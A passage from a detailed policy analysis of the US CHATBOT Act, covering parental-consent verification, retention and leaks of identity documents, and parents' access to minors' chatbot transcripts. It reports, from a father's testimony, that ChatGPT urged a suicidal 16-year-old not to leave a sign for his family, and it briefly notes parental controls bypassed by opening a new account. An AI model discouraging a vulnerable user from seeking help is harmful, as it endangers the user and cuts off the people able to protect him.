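| Phone call to trained staff | Voice and answers to questions | Staff judge by ear | Weak |
| Video call with trained staff | Face, voice and answers | Staff judge by sight | Weak unless she shows a document |
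| ID number checked against a database | Driving licence or Social Security number | Good, if the number is her own | Fair, since someone else could type it |
| Knowledge questions | Details that locate her records, plus answers | Fair | Fair |
| Photo ID matched to a face | Images of the document and her face | Strong | Strong |
| Email or text message with a confirming step | Email address or phone number | Very weak | Very weak |

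None of these methods proves parenthood. A driving licence doesn't list its holder's children, and a shared surname or address is weak evidence, because an aunt or an older brother may have both. A birth certificate would be enough proof for many families, but no method on the list requires one.

As a safeguard when parents verify with a payment card, the payment system must notify the main account holder of each transaction, so a mother whose daughter borrowed her card could find out, though only afterwards. In 2021 FPF described this method as involving a small charge. The current rule refers only to a "transaction", which appears to let the provider of a free chatbot check a card without charging it.

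Knowledge questions draw on records about the parent, such as the city where she was born. The COPPA Rule requires questions that a child of 12 or younger in the household couldn't reasonably answer. That test is sensible for COPPA, which only protects children up to that age. The CHATBOT Act would apply the same standard to teenagers, but a 16-year-old may well know her mother's birthplace and every street the family has lived on.

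The email and text methods require the least from parents. The confirming step can be a second message, a letter or a phone call to the parent. A teenager who controls both the address and the phone number she supplied can pass any of these checks. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2005) explains the email method as part of a "sliding scale", under which a company could use a lighter check if it kept children's information for internal use.

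The current rule keeps that limit. Only a company that does not "disclose" children's personal information may rely on email or text. Sharing data with a contractor that supports the service's internal operations generally doesn't count as disclosure, but making the data public does. A chatbot that keeps conversations private might therefore qualify, but a companion app that lets minors publish their chats probably would not.

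In *Husted, We Have A(I) Problem*, published in The American Spectator, David McGarry of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance argues that parental consent requires far more data than an age check, because a company must establish who the parent is, who the child is and whether they are related. He was writing about the CHAT Act, a separate bill from Senator Jon Husted. The COPPA methods largely let companies take an adult's word about the relationship, which weakens his objection. Companies therefore collect less data than McGarry expects, but the consent is also less "verifiable" than its name suggests.

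### Would companies ask for ID anyway?

A company counts as compliant under section 4(a)(4) if it meets COPPA's requirement to make reasonable efforts, given the available technology, to notify a parent and obtain consent. Under section 4(c), nothing in section 4 requires a company to demand government-issued ID, either for "relationship verification" or for consent. Reason Foundation still expects that the need to verify family relationships will push companies towards government IDs and biometric data.

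The two clauses are mostly consistent. Because ID is only one of several accepted methods, a company that collects passports gets no extra legal protection under section 4(a)(4) over one that checks a payment card, and neither gains any by demanding more proof than COPPA does. The COPPA Rule in the eCFR, the government's online collection of federal regulations, defines obtaining consent as making "any reasonable effort" to notify a parent and get their authorisation. A company that used an accepted method properly would therefore have a good defence even if the person who consented was the child's cousin.

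This protection makes the argument from fear of liability weaker here than it is for identifying minors, where the April text gives companies no comparable protection. The clause may protect companies too much. It deems them compliant with "this subsection", which also contains the duties to offer a family account and lock a teen's settings. Read literally, the clause could let a company that handled notice and consent properly skip both duties. A court would probably resist a reading that made those duties pointless, but the drafters could avoid the problem by limiting the clause to notice and consent.

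Cost could still steer companies towards automated checks, including ID scans. If a million parents each needed a five-minute call to consent to keeping their teenagers' existing accounts open, and all did so in the month before the Act took effect, the calls would take about 83,000 hours. That is a month's work for roughly 500 full-time staff. A company in that position would prefer to use cards, knowledge questions, messages or ID scans. If it already had a contractor scanning adults' documents to check their ages, using the same contractor for parents might be easiest.

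Companies have more reason to want strong proof for a family account than for consent to a teen's account, because a person who wrongly obtains a family account can read what the teen writes, not just let her use a chatbot. For children under 13, the COPPA Rule already requires a company to ensure that anyone asking to review a child's information is a parent, and it protects a company that follows reasonable procedures in good faith. The April text gives parents access to a teen's conversations without an equivalent check or protection. A company might reasonably accept a text message for consent and then ask for an ID before it opens the family account.

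A similar problem arises in the 90 days after a company closes an existing account, because the April text has no procedure for confirming who is asking for a copy of the data. CCIA warns that the duty to supply copies would require new public-facing systems for sending out sensitive data. An impostor who fooled such a system could get the data without breaking into the company's servers.

Congress could spare parents from handing over documents by stating that an accepted verification method is also enough for the family account. But this would make it easier for the wrong adult to see a teenager's conversations. Stronger proof of identity protects the teenager's privacy but reduces the parent's, and critics who object to both ID checks and parental access rarely acknowledge this trade-off.

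### Families that don't fit the procedure

The company needs consent from only one parent. If a teenager's separated parents disagree and her father consents, the company has complied. Only the parent who gave consent has the right to withdraw it, so her mother could not use that provision to close the account. The mother would have to persuade the father or go to family court.

Disputes over a family account could be worse. The April text has no rule for two parents who want different settings, or for a parent whom a court has barred from contacting the child. An ID check would show that the barred parent was an adult and perhaps that they shared the child's surname, but it would not reveal the court order.

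The bill's definition of "parent" includes a legal guardian. A guardian can usually prove her status with a court order, but none of the standard consent methods uses one, so she would go through the same check as any other adult. Grandparents raising a child without a court order could easily pass a card or ID check, even though the law might not recognise them as guardians.

Foster carers face a similar difficulty, because a state agency often has legal custody of the child. Federal law lets foster carers make many everyday decisions, such as whether a child may join a club. The April text doesn't settle whether approving a chatbot account is one of them. A cautious carer might refer the request to a caseworker. A teenager who has moved between several homes could have consent from someone she no longer lives with.

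The bill also defines a teen only by age. A 17-year-old whom a court has emancipated, giving her most of an adult's legal rights, would still need a parent's consent to open an account, and she may have no parent able to give it. An exception for emancipated minors would fix this, but the company would then have to check her court papers.

Parents without a bank card or government ID depend on which methods the company offers. The COPPA Rule accepts signed forms and phone calls, but neither the rule nor the April text requires companies to offer them. About 4 per cent of American households had no bank account in 2023, according to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. A recent immigrant may also have too few records for knowledge questions to work. If every company had to offer at least one method that needed no card or document, most of these parents could consent, though the check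 would be easier to cheat.

Some parents who could pass a check will never finish it. FPF (2023) reports that guardians often don't know what verifiable parental consent is or why it is required, and that they receive requests while cooking, driving or working. If a parent abandons the form halfway, the teenager is in the same legal position as if the parent had refused.

### What companies and their contractors could keep

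Under Section 7(c) of the April text, a company that "voluntarily" collects personal data to comply with the Act may use it only for that purpose and may keep it only as long as it needs to comply or, at a minimum, to show that it complied. The same limits apply to third parties acting for the company, such as verification contractors.

The word "voluntarily" could let a company argue that section 7(c) doesn't apply to data it collects for parental consent, because the Act requires that consent. This argument is weakest for identity documents. Section 4(c) makes clear that the company didn't have to ask for them, so its decision to do so looks voluntary. The argument is stronger for the mother's email address, which the company needs to contact her. Deleting "voluntarily" would remove the doubt.

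Section 7(c) also doesn't say how many days a company may keep the documents. A company could show that it checked a passport by recording the date, method and result, without keeping a picture. But its lawyers might want to keep the picture in case the FTC questioned the check, and the general federal time limit for civil penalties is five years. An enforcer could argue that keeping passport pictures for five years is more than "minimally necessary", and the company would have to take that risk because the text sets no clear limit.

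Under the COPPA Rule, a company that checks a parent's government ID against a database must delete the ID promptly once verification is complete. If it compares a photo ID with the parent's face, it must promptly delete both images after confirming the match. The rule sets no such deletion condition for card details, recordings of video calls or signed forms.

These deletion duties should also matter indirectly for teenagers. They are part of the accepted methods, so a company that kept the images would not have followed the method and would weaken its claim to protection under section 4(a)(4). It could still argue that the check itself was a reasonable effort. The COPPA duty refers to the company's own records, whereas section 7(c) expressly covers contractors, so the bill would add a clearer limit on documents held by contractors than the method alone provides.

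Contractors differ in what they keep. Yoti, the age-estimation supplier, says it deletes a face image once it has estimated the person's age. Kids Web Services, a parental-consent service owned by Epic Games, keeps a record of parents it has verified so that they can skip the check in other apps. This reuse means parents hand over their details less often, but section 7(c) might prevent it. If a contractor verified a mother for a chatbot, using that result to approve her for a video game would serve a purpose other than complying with the Act, so she might have to prove her identity again for the game.

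Only the FTC could enforce section 7(c), so if the company kept a parent's licence for too long, the parent would depend on the agency to act. The section doesn't require encryption or any other security measure. According to CADE's summary of its letter, the Center for Democracy & Technology complains more broadly that the bill lacks sufficient privacy safeguards.

### When identity documents leak

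In October 2025 Discord, a messaging service, announced that a breach at a customer-support contractor might have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' government IDs. The American Spectator quotes Discord's statement that the contractor used the photographs to review "age-related appeals". Discord did not say how long the contractor had held them.

McGarry cites two other companies, AU10TIX and Outabox. AU10TIX checks identities for clients including Uber, TikTok, X and LinkedIn. In 2024 it emerged that login details for an AU10TIX system, which contained links to images of identity documents, had been online for more than a year. AU10TIX said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the data. The same year, Outabox, which supplied facial recognition to physical venues, suffered a breach of more than a million consumer records. The breach shows the danger of storing faces and licences,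 though it did not involve online age checks.

A breach at Tea, an app where women share information about men they date, is clearer evidence of the risk of keeping verification documents. In July 2025, intruders obtained about 13,000 selfies and ID photographs that women had submitted to verify their accounts. The images were stored in an old, poorly secured system. They came from users who had joined before February 2024, so Tea had kept them for at least 17 months. Deleting them promptly after verification would have prevented the leak.

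CCIA claims that several of the most devastating recent data breaches arose directly from age verification systems, but its letter names none. "Devastating" is hard to justify by the number of victims alone, since the largest breaches of other kinds have affected more than a hundred million people. But a leaked licence is more harmful than a leaked password, because the victim can't change their face or date of birth.

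The April text of the CHATBOT Act would not have covered Discord, whose primary function is messaging between people. If the Discord breach had instead happened at a chatbot company's contractor, COPPA's deletion duty would probably not have applied, because the users were disputing their own ages rather than consenting as parents. Section 7(c) of the Act probably would have applied if the company had collected the documents to comply with the Act. It would have barred the contractor from keeping photographs from closed appeals longer than necessary, but not from holding those still under review.

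The CHATBOT Act could put the identity documents of adults without children at risk, as well as those of parents. The Center for Democracy & Technology objects that the bill gives users no way to contest a finding that they are minors. A company would probably create its own appeals process, and an adult's easiest way to win an appeal would be to upload an ID.

Deleting documents promptly reduces the damage from a breach, but it helps less the longer an intruder has access. Suppose a contractor receives 1,000 documents a day and an intruder has access for ten days. If the contractor deletes each document after one day, the intruder can obtain about 11,000, including those already stored and those that arrive during the breach. If it keeps each document for a year, the intruder can obtain about 375,000. But if the intruder has access for a year, as someone with the AU10TIX login might have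 had, they can obtain about 366,000 even with one-day deletion. A retention limit therefore needs to be combined with security measures that detect intruders quickly, which section 7(c) does not require.

Methods that use no document avoid this risk. A company that verifies parents by text message holds no copies of licences that could leak, although a breach could still link teenagers to their parents' phone numbers. Card checks reveal more, but a payment processor can handle the card number so that the chatbot company never stores it. Banks can also replace a stolen card within days.

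A parent's phone could also check her ID and face and send the company only the result. Some digital driving licences can already confirm that the holder is over 18 without revealing a name or address. But the COPPA Rule's face-matching method requires trained staff to confirm that the photographs match, so the images have to leave the phone. A company that wanted to keep the images on the phone would need to show that its method met the rule's general standard. It could also seek approval from an FTC-authorised industry programme that oversees COPPA compliance, which may accept methods the rule doesn't list.

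## What parents could read in a child's conversations

A family account would let an adult who has passed the company's check read the child's conversations. Section 5(a)(3) of the U.S. Senate's April text gives the parent a "full record" of the minor's conversations and activity, and features to "monitor, analyze, and understand, at scale" what the record contains. The text doesn't define "activity", so the record could include when a child logs in and which features she uses, as well as both sides of each conversation.

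The analysis features matter because few parents could read a full record. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, left more than 3,000 pages of conversations with ChatGPT, his father told NBC News. At two minutes a page, reading them would take more than 100 hours. A company could meet the requirement for analysis features with a search box, a weekly list of topics or an AI-written summary, but it would still have to provide the transcript.

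Section 5(a)(4) also entitles the parent to an alert when the minor tries to "bypass, disable, or violate" any of the six controls in section 5(a)(1), such as the time limit and the notification switch. Under the April text, a parent would get an alert if a child tried to keep chatting past her time limit, but not if she wrote that she wanted to die.

The August substitute's duty to notify parents about a suicidal minor fills this gap, but its sponsors describe its scope differently. In remarks published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz limits the duty to family accounts. The Office of Senator John Curtis describes a duty to notify a parent as soon as feasible if a minor asks about suicide, and doesn't mention family accounts. If Curtis's description is right, parents on the consent-only route would also hear about a crisis, though they couldn't read the conversation that led to it.

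### Which parents would get the record

The parent of a child under 13 would always have access, because the child couldn't use the chatbot without a family account. The COPPA Rule already lets parents review the personal information a service has collected from a child under 13, which arguably includes what the child typed. The family account would also let parents read the chatbot's replies and use the analysis tools, and they would no longer have to make a request each time.

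COPPA gives parents of teenagers no such right, so the bill would change more for them. A parent who consents to a 15-year-old's account but declines the family account gets no transcript, no analysis tools and no alerts about attempts to bypass the locked settings. The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026) is less precise. It says the "safeguard account features" would be fixed in place for teens without a family account, just after listing features that include the monitoring tools.

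A teenager has no say in which option her parent chooses, and the parent can change it later. Suppose a 16-year-old has used a chatbot for a year on the consent-only route, knowing that her parents can't see what she writes. Her father then opens a family account. The April text doesn't limit the "full record" to conversations after the account opens, so, taken literally, it would let him read the whole year. Congress could prevent this by starting the record on the day the family account opens.

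The parent's right covers the conversations of a "child or teen", so it presumably ends when the user turns 18, but no clause requires the company to cut off the parent's access or transfer the account to the user.

### What the "most protective" default means for access

Section 5(b)(1) requires every control or setting in section 5(a) to default to the option that gives "the most protective level of control" over the minor's use. For transcripts, this could mean letting parents read everything if the aim is to protect the child from the chatbot, or keeping transcripts from parents if the aim is to protect the child's private thoughts.

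The wording favours open access, because it refers to control over the child's use of the chatbot and doesn't mention privacy. A company could also argue that access is a parent's right rather than a setting, and that it needs only to provide a page where she can read the record. Such a company might wait for her to open the page, while one that treated access as a setting might send every parent a daily digest unless she turned it off.

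A parent could not give up the right under either reading of the Act. A mother might want to promise her 16-year-old daughter that she will manage the time limit but won't read the conversations. She could keep that promise by not looking, but her daughter would have to trust her, because the company would have no duty to offer an account that enforced it.

### Whether the child would know

The April text doesn't require a company to tell a minor that a parent can read the minor's conversations. Section 5(c) requires the company to explain the controls to the parent before anyone opens a family account. Each default setting must also carry a disclosure that an ordinary consumer can understand, but the text doesn't require the disclosure to appear on the child's screen. A parent can switch on a label informing the child that the chatbot is an AI, but the label doesn't disclose who else sees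 the conversation.

Section 5(d) gives minors a way to report violations of the controls, which assumes that minors know something about those controls. A teenager whose parent consented at sign-up might guess that they exist, but a 12-year-old who finds the account already set up on a tablet might not know about them.

The Kids Online Safety Act, as introduced in the Senate in 2025, would require platforms to tell minors when parental tools are in effect. Britain's Children's Code, a set of data-protection standards for online services, expects a service to show children an obvious sign when a parent is monitoring them. Adding a similar requirement to the CHATBOT Act would cost companies little. Some children might stop confiding in the chatbot if they were told, but without the notice they would confide in it wrongly believing that their conversations were private.

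### What parents knew in the cases behind the bill

In *Written Testimony* to a Senate subcommittee, Matthew Raine (2025) describes how little the family knew about his son Adam's use of ChatGPT. Adam's parents believed it was a study tool and had no idea he was suicidal. About a week after his death, they got into his phone, expecting to find bullying or trouble on social media, and instead found his conversations with ChatGPT. Over several months, it had gone from helping with homework to being his closest confidant. When Adam told it that he wanted to leave a sign for his family to find, so that someone would stop him, it urged him not to leave one.

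OpenAI has denied in court that it is responsible for Adam's death, and says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Raine says that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. Whoever is to blame, even a simple search of the record for the word "suicide" would have alerted his parents.

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. According to the lawsuit brought by his mother, Megan Garcia, his parents saw him withdraw from his usual life, sent him to a therapist and took away his phone. They didn't know what the chatbot was telling him. Garcia, one of three parents who testified at a Senate hearing in September 2025, told the senators that the company was still withholding her son's last messages as trade secrets (Lima-Strong, 2025, *US Senate Hearing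 On ‘Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots’*).

Another mother, who testified as Jane Doe, found her son's Character.AI conversations while he was still alive. He had been harming himself, and she took his phone to look for a reason. Her case is the most direct evidence that reading a transcript can help, because she learned from it why her son had changed. By then the harm had gone on for months, and a family account might have shortened it.

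These cases support a stronger argument for letting parents read chatbot conversations than the general claim that parents should supervise their children. A friend or teacher whom a teenager confides in can call her parents, but no such person takes part in a chatbot conversation. Critics of monitoring say that parents do better when their children choose to tell them things. Adam's chatbot discouraged him from telling his parents, so waiting for him to speak would have failed. The company already held the conversations, and supporters can fairly ask why its systems and staff should be able to examine a suicidal child's messages when his parents cannot.

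It is harder to say whether the April text would have saved either boy. Adam's parents would have received a consent request, but if they thought they were approving a homework helper, they might well have declined the family account and so had no access to his conversations. In *Questions for the Record* (Raine, 2025), his father says that with any warning or oversight, Adam's parents would never have let him use the chatbot. This suggests a frank warning in the consent notice might have mattered more than a transcript. Sewell's parents already knew something was wrong and were looking for the cause, so they would have had a reason to open the record, which makes his case the better argument for transcript access. Adam's case better supports an alert that doesn't depend on a parent's suspicion.

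Both outcomes also depend on the company knowing that the user is a minor. A family account can't help a child whom the company treats as an adult, and Tech Policy Press' *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* notes that the platforms in these lawsuits allegedly had no reliable way to tell that their users were children.

The bereaved parents prefer the GUARD Act, which would keep minors off companion chatbots. The Raines, Garcia and another parent, Mandi Furniss, wrote to Senate leaders in April to support it. According to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots*, their letter criticised proposals that put most of the burden on children and parents, but didn't name the Cruz bill. Raine calls it "offensive" and "ineffective" to shift responsibility to parents for a product whose design endangers its users. He also lists the complete lack of parental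 controls as one of the two problems his family faced, so he objects to relying on controls in place of a safe product.

### What the supporters say about access

The sponsors present parents' access to conversations as part of the bill's purpose. In their April release from the Senate Commerce Committee, they promise controls "to access and monitor a child's conversations". In a statement in *Curtis, Colleagues Introduce Bill Giving Parents Control Over Kids’ AI Chatbot Use*, from Senator John Curtis' office, Senator Schiff cites cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm and emotional dependency, and calls the bill a first step.

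None of the 19 organisations quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Statements of Support for CHATBOT Act* mentions a parent's right to read a child's conversations. They praise parental consent, protective defaults, time limits and the ban on targeted advertising. Encode AI says that parents deserve "real tools", and the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, says that they have almost none. The Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission of the Southern Baptist Convention comes closest to offering a principle that would justify access when it says that parents, not governments or companies, have the fundamental responsibility for raising children. One of the 19 statements, from the Abundance Institute, is about a different bill, the JAWBONE Act, which concerns government pressure on online platforms.

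The HSA Coalition supports the Act but has doubts about its whole approach. It says mandatory family accounts may help spare children from harm, but the safeguard still depends on vigilant parents and family. It compares this with social media, where busy parents with parental controls were a fragile defence.

The American Counseling Association also backs the bill, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's August list, although counsellors rely on young people trusting that most of what they say will stay private. The collection contains no statement from the association, so it may back the bill more for the protective settings or the new duties on suicide than for the transcript.

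### One design for ages 8 to 17

EFF objects that the bill would make companies build the same monitoring system for 8-year-olds, 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds, though parents have very different expectations for each age. It points out that a 17-year-old doesn't need a parent's permission to borrow a library book or search Google. Reason Foundation similarly objects that mandating one design would freeze products as they are when the law passes and treat that design as suitable for every chatbot.

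A parent who thinks a 17-year-old should have privacy can decline the family account. EFF's criticism is stronger for families that use the account, because a parent can't adjust a teenager's settings without also getting the transcript. The parent of an 8-year-old may want to read every word, while the parent of a 16-year-old may want to know only if something is seriously wrong, but both get the same account under the April text.

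Parental controls don't have to include access to a child's messages. The Kids Online Safety Act, as introduced in 2025, would let parents manage a minor's settings and see how much time the minor spends on a platform, but it states that its section on safeguards and parental tools doesn't require the platform to disclose the minor's messages or search history.

ITIF is unusual in praising the bill's reliance on parents while worrying about the conversation logs. It accepts that parents often have a legitimate safety reason to see them. But it warns that requiring companies to collect them carries serious risks for older adolescents, who need more autonomy and room to explore their identities, and for children whose parents don't have their best interests in mind. ITIF prefers easy-to-use parental controls, such as time limits, privacy settings and content filters, with room for families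 to differ.

### Questions teenagers wouldn't ask in front of a parent

ITIF says that many young people use chatbots to discuss things they feel unable to raise in person, including their sexuality, health and relationships. A 2025 Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 supports part of this claim. About 72 per cent had used an AI companion, and around a third of those users had discussed something important or serious with one instead of with a person.

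ITIF also cites a finding, which it attributes to Stanford, that one in eight adolescents uses chatbots for mental-health advice. The figure matches a 2025 survey of 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 by Ryan McBain and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open*. In that survey, 13 per cent had asked a chatbot for such advice, and most of them called it helpful. The rate was 22 per cent among those aged 18 to 21, so it must have been lower than one in eight among the minors the CHATBOT Act would cover. Neither survey asked whether young people would stop seeking advice from chatbots if a parent could read the conversation.

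Research on medical confidentiality comes closer to that question. In a 1997 trial, Carol Ford and colleagues randomly assigned 562 pupils at three Californian high schools to hear different recordings of a visit to a doctor. When the doctor promised confidentiality, 67 per cent said they would go back, compared with 53 per cent when the doctor didn't mention it. The figure was 72 per cent when the promise had no exceptions and 62 per cent when it had an exception for serious danger.

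In a survey published in 2002, Diane Reddy and colleagues asked 950 girls under 18 at family-planning clinics in Wisconsin what they would do if the clinic had to tell their parents they were seeking contraception. About 59 per cent said they would stop using some or all of the clinic's sexual health services, or delay testing or treatment for infections.

Both studies recorded what young people said they would do, which may differ from their actual behavior. Chatbots also differ from clinics because a teenager can switch between them in seconds, so letting parents read transcripts on a well-known service might lead her to use a less careful one. She loses less by leaving a chatbot if its advice was poor. A clinic that tests for infections provides something she needs, whereas CCDH found that ChatGPT often gave harmful answers to accounts posing as 13-year-olds. If chatbots become reliably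 safe for minors, scaring teenagers away from them will do more harm, and the safety argument for transcripts will weaken.

### Unsafe homes

The objection about abusive families is often mentioned alongside the CHATBOT Act, but the best-known person to raise it, Representative Frank Pallone of New Jersey, was discussing other legislation. *Family accounts would be mandated for kids in chatbots bill*, Mollenkamp's April report on the bill for CQ Roll Call, quotes Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, warning of harm to "kids in unsupportive or even abusive households". He was speaking in the debate on the House children's safety package, one section of which would have given parents control over a child's messaging. His warning concerned a version of the package that predated the agreement he and Guthrie announced in June.

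His reasoning still fits the Senate bill, arguably better, because a full record shows a parent what a child is thinking, while control over messaging only lets the parent decide whom the child talks to. A girl who asks a chatbot whether what her stepfather does is normal would leave a record that he may be able to read. Parents are the perpetrators in roughly three-quarters of the child maltreatment that American authorities confirm, so abuse by a parent is a central case for any rule that treats parents as protectors.

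Hostility short of abuse is more common and harder to measure. The Trevor Project, a suicide-prevention charity for LGBTQ young people, surveyed about 28,500 of them aged 13 to 24 for its 2023 report, and fewer than 40 per cent described their home as affirming. The charity recruited respondents through social media advertisements, so they don't represent all LGBTQ young people, and a home that isn't affirming isn't necessarily dangerous. But a transcript could reveal a teenager's sexuality to her parents before she had decided to tell anyone.

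The April text has no exception for these children. A teenager in an unsafe home might avoid exposure if her parent never opens a family account, but the parent decides, and a controlling parent is probably more likely than others to want the record. A child under 13 can't use a chatbot without a family account. The published descriptions of the substitute's suicide alert don't mention an exception either, so a company might have to notify the person whose conduct had made the child suicidal.

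One model is the federal medical-privacy rules, which let a clinician refuse to treat a parent as a child's representative if the clinician reasonably believes that the parent is abusing the child, or that giving the parent that role could endanger the child. A chatbot company would find this standard harder to apply, because it has never met the family and would have to judge from messages that might be fiction or a teenager's attempt to escape supervision. When a child describes abuse, the company could still withhold the conversation from the parent while trained staff review it. ITIF proposes that Congress require chatbots in roles similar to a teacher's or therapist's to report abuse, as those professionals must. Where parents can read transcripts, such a duty would work only if the report reached the authorities before the parent saw the conversation.

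### What research on parental monitoring found

Supporters can point to many studies in which closely monitored teenagers get into less trouble. In the federal government's 2021 survey of more than 17,000 high-school students, 86 per cent said their parents or other adults in the family usually knew where they were going and with whom. Those students were less likely than others to report drug use, violence or suicide attempts.

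Such surveys measure what parents know but not how they found out. Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr separated the two in a 2000 study of 703 Swedish 14-year-olds and their parents. Most of the parents' knowledge came from what the children chose to tell them. The children's openness was also more closely linked to good behaviour than the parents' questions or rules were. The study collected data at only one point in time, so it can't establish whether openness prevents trouble or whether children with nothing to hide talk more.

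In a Dutch study published in 2013, Skyler Hawk and colleagues surveyed 497 adolescents, about 13 years old at the start, and both their parents over three years. When adolescents felt that their parents invaded their privacy, the parents knew less about them a year later, apparently because the adolescents had become more secretive. Critics would expect a family account to have the same effect. But the adolescents were reporting intrusions such as snooping, which may damage trust more than supervision that a family has agreed on.

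Children tend to dislike software that reports on them. Arup Kumar Ghosh and colleagues analysed 736 reviews of 37 parental-control and safety apps, all posted on Google's app store by young people aged 8 to 19, and found that 76 per cent gave one star. Many reviewers said the apps invaded their privacy and harmed their relationship with their parents. Children who are content with an app rarely review it, so the percentage overstates the dislike.

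These results apply only partly to chatbots. A parent who asks where a teenager is going can get an answer from the teenager or her friends, but nobody else takes part in her chatbot conversations. The secrecy that Hawk's team found would also take a different form, since a teenager could log out or use another service, leaving her parents with a reassuring but incomplete record. The research gives good reason to doubt that routinely reading conversations would tell parents more about an ordinary teenager. It doesn't test whether a transcript helps the parents of a child in crisis, which is the case the bill's supporters care about most.

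### Alerts and summaries in place of transcripts

Several companies already give parents some oversight without letting them read the conversation. OpenAI announced safety features for teenagers in the week of the September 2025 hearing, according to Semafor's *Uncommon bonds*, and released parental controls for ChatGPT later that month. Once a parent and a teen link their accounts, the parent can set quiet hours and switch off memory, voice or image generation, but can't read the chats. If the software detects signs of serious danger, trained staff review the case and may alert the parent, sharing only the information needed to keep the teen safe.

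| Service | What the company announced that parents would see | Alert about danger |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI), 2025 | Settings, but no conversations | Yes, after human review |
| Meta AI and AI characters, 2025 | Topics the teen discusses, but no transcripts | Not part of the announcement |
| Gemini for under-13s (Google), 2025 | Notice of the child's first use, and a switch to turn Gemini off | Not part of the announcement |
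| Character.AI, 2025 | Weekly email with time spent and most-used characters | Not part of the announcement |

Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026 while it built a new version with these controls. Character.AI's weekly email matters less now that the company has ended open-ended chat for under-18s.

The April text would let parents read everything in a child's conversations but wouldn't require anyone to warn them of danger. OpenAI's system shows parents only such warnings. If the substitute's family account still includes the full record, OpenAI, which supports the bill, would have to build the transcript access it left out of its own controls.

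The voluntary controls are also easy to bypass. A teenager can unlink her ChatGPT account, although OpenAI tells the parent when she does. Raine cites a *Washington Post* columnist, Geoffrey Fowler, who got past the controls within minutes by logging out and opening a new account. The same method would defeat a family account unless the company recognised the new user as a minor.

Senator Husted's CHAT Act 2.0 would require companion chatbots to adopt something closer to OpenAI's approach. The July text from the U.S. Senate (2026) requires controls that let a parent "monitor and limit" a minor's use, plus a notification if the minor expresses suicidal thoughts. Its list of protective settings doesn't include a full record, so a company could probably comply by providing summaries and alerts.

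Alerts also threaten privacy, because they depend on accurately detecting something rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If that rate held for a million teenagers, 1,500 would have such conversations in a given week. Suppose the software caught 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 1,350 correctly and almost 10,000 by mistake, so only about one alert in eight would be right.

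A company that sent every alert would frighten thousands of families, and some would stop paying attention. Having staff check each flag first would frighten fewer families, but strangers would then read the private messages of about 11,000 teenagers a week. Giving parents a transcript avoids the need for staff review only if the parents read it in time.

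## How long conversations would be kept and who else could reach them

A parent can read a conversation only if someone has kept it, so the family account would give companies a reason to store what minors write. An intruder, a court or a buyer of the company might later obtain those records. The CHATBOT Act also lets parents order the deletion of the chatbot's memory, but not of the record that the parent reads.

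### Memory and the full record

Under section 5(a)(2) of the U.S. Senate's April text, a parent can limit how long the chatbot may use a minor's messages and personal data to write replies. The limit can be a period of time or a number of inputs. Once that limit is reached, the company must delete the material from "any memory" that the chatbot uses to generate its output. Section 5(a)(3) covers the full record and sets no minimum or maximum retention period.

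The memory limit seems intended more for safety than privacy. The April text requires the Government Accountability Office to study "model drift", including how many inputs or how much time it takes for a chatbot to depart from its intended behaviour. A shorter memory may reduce drift, but it does not shrink the company's archive of conversations.

Suppose a mother sets a 7-day memory limit on a chatbot, and on day 1 her 12-year-old daughter tells it that a boy at school frightens her.

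| | Day 1 | Day 8, after the limit expires |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Can use the message in its replies | Has no copy in memory |
| Parent | Can read the message and the reply | Can still read both |
| Company | Holds the message in memory and in the record | Holds it in the record, and perhaps in backups and safety logs |

If the girl asks on day 8 what to do about the boy, she will have to explain again who he is. If she had mentioned him a second time on day 6, the chatbot could use that message until day 13. A limit on the number of inputs is less predictable, because fifty inputs might last one evening of frequent messages or 25 days at two messages a day.

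Some products use the conversation history itself as memory. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's past conversations as well as a list of saved facts. A company with such a product would have to remove expired messages from everything the chatbot can search, while keeping a copy for the parent elsewhere.

Summaries for parents create a smaller problem. Read strictly, the memory limit forbids a chatbot from using expired messages to generate output, so a company could not use the same chatbot to summarise a month of conversations. Congress could avoid this by applying the limit only to replies the minor sees.

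### EFF's "permanent, centralized record"

EFF told the Senate Commerce Committee that the bill would require companies to create a "permanent, centralized record" of teenagers' conversations. The April text contains neither word and creates no national database. Each company would hold the conversations from its own chatbot. The record would be centralized only in the sense that each company would have all of a teenager's conversations with its chatbot in one place, which is already true of most chatbots that save a user's history.

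"Permanent" is harder to judge, because "full record" has two plausible meanings. It could mean every conversation since the minor joined, in which case the company must keep them all for as long as the family account is open. It could also mean that the parent must be able to see everything the company still has. Under the second reading, a company that deleted conversations after 30 days would comply by showing the parent the last 30 days.

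The second reading has some support in the bill's wording, which specifies when companies must delete data and when they may keep it but never says they must keep conversations. But a full record of a child's conversations ordinarily means all of them, and a parent who found only the last month might reasonably complain that the record was incomplete. A company that deletes conversations early risks a penalty under the first reading, while one that keeps a teenager's conversations for years breaks no rule in the April text, so most companies would probably keep them. EFF is therefore right that the text would encourage a permanent record, though wrong that it requires one.

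The claim doesn't apply to a teenager on the consent-only route. The bill doesn't entitle parents on that route to see a record of the conversations, so it gives the company no reason to keep one.

### Whether any other rule would cap it

COPPA would limit how long a company could keep data on children under 13. The COPPA Rule lets a company keep a child's personal information only as long as reasonably necessary for the purpose for which it was collected, and it bans indefinite retention. The company must also publish a written policy with a timeframe for deletion. The April text leaves COPPA in force, so these duties would apply to the family account.

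COPPA and the bill might allow companies to keep conversations for a long time. A company could argue that showing conversations to parents is one of its purposes, and that it therefore needs an 8-year-old's messages until the family account closes. If the account stayed open until the child turned 18, that would be ten years. The FTC could object that parents don't need to read decade-old conversations, but neither COPPA nor the bill sets a specific maximum period.

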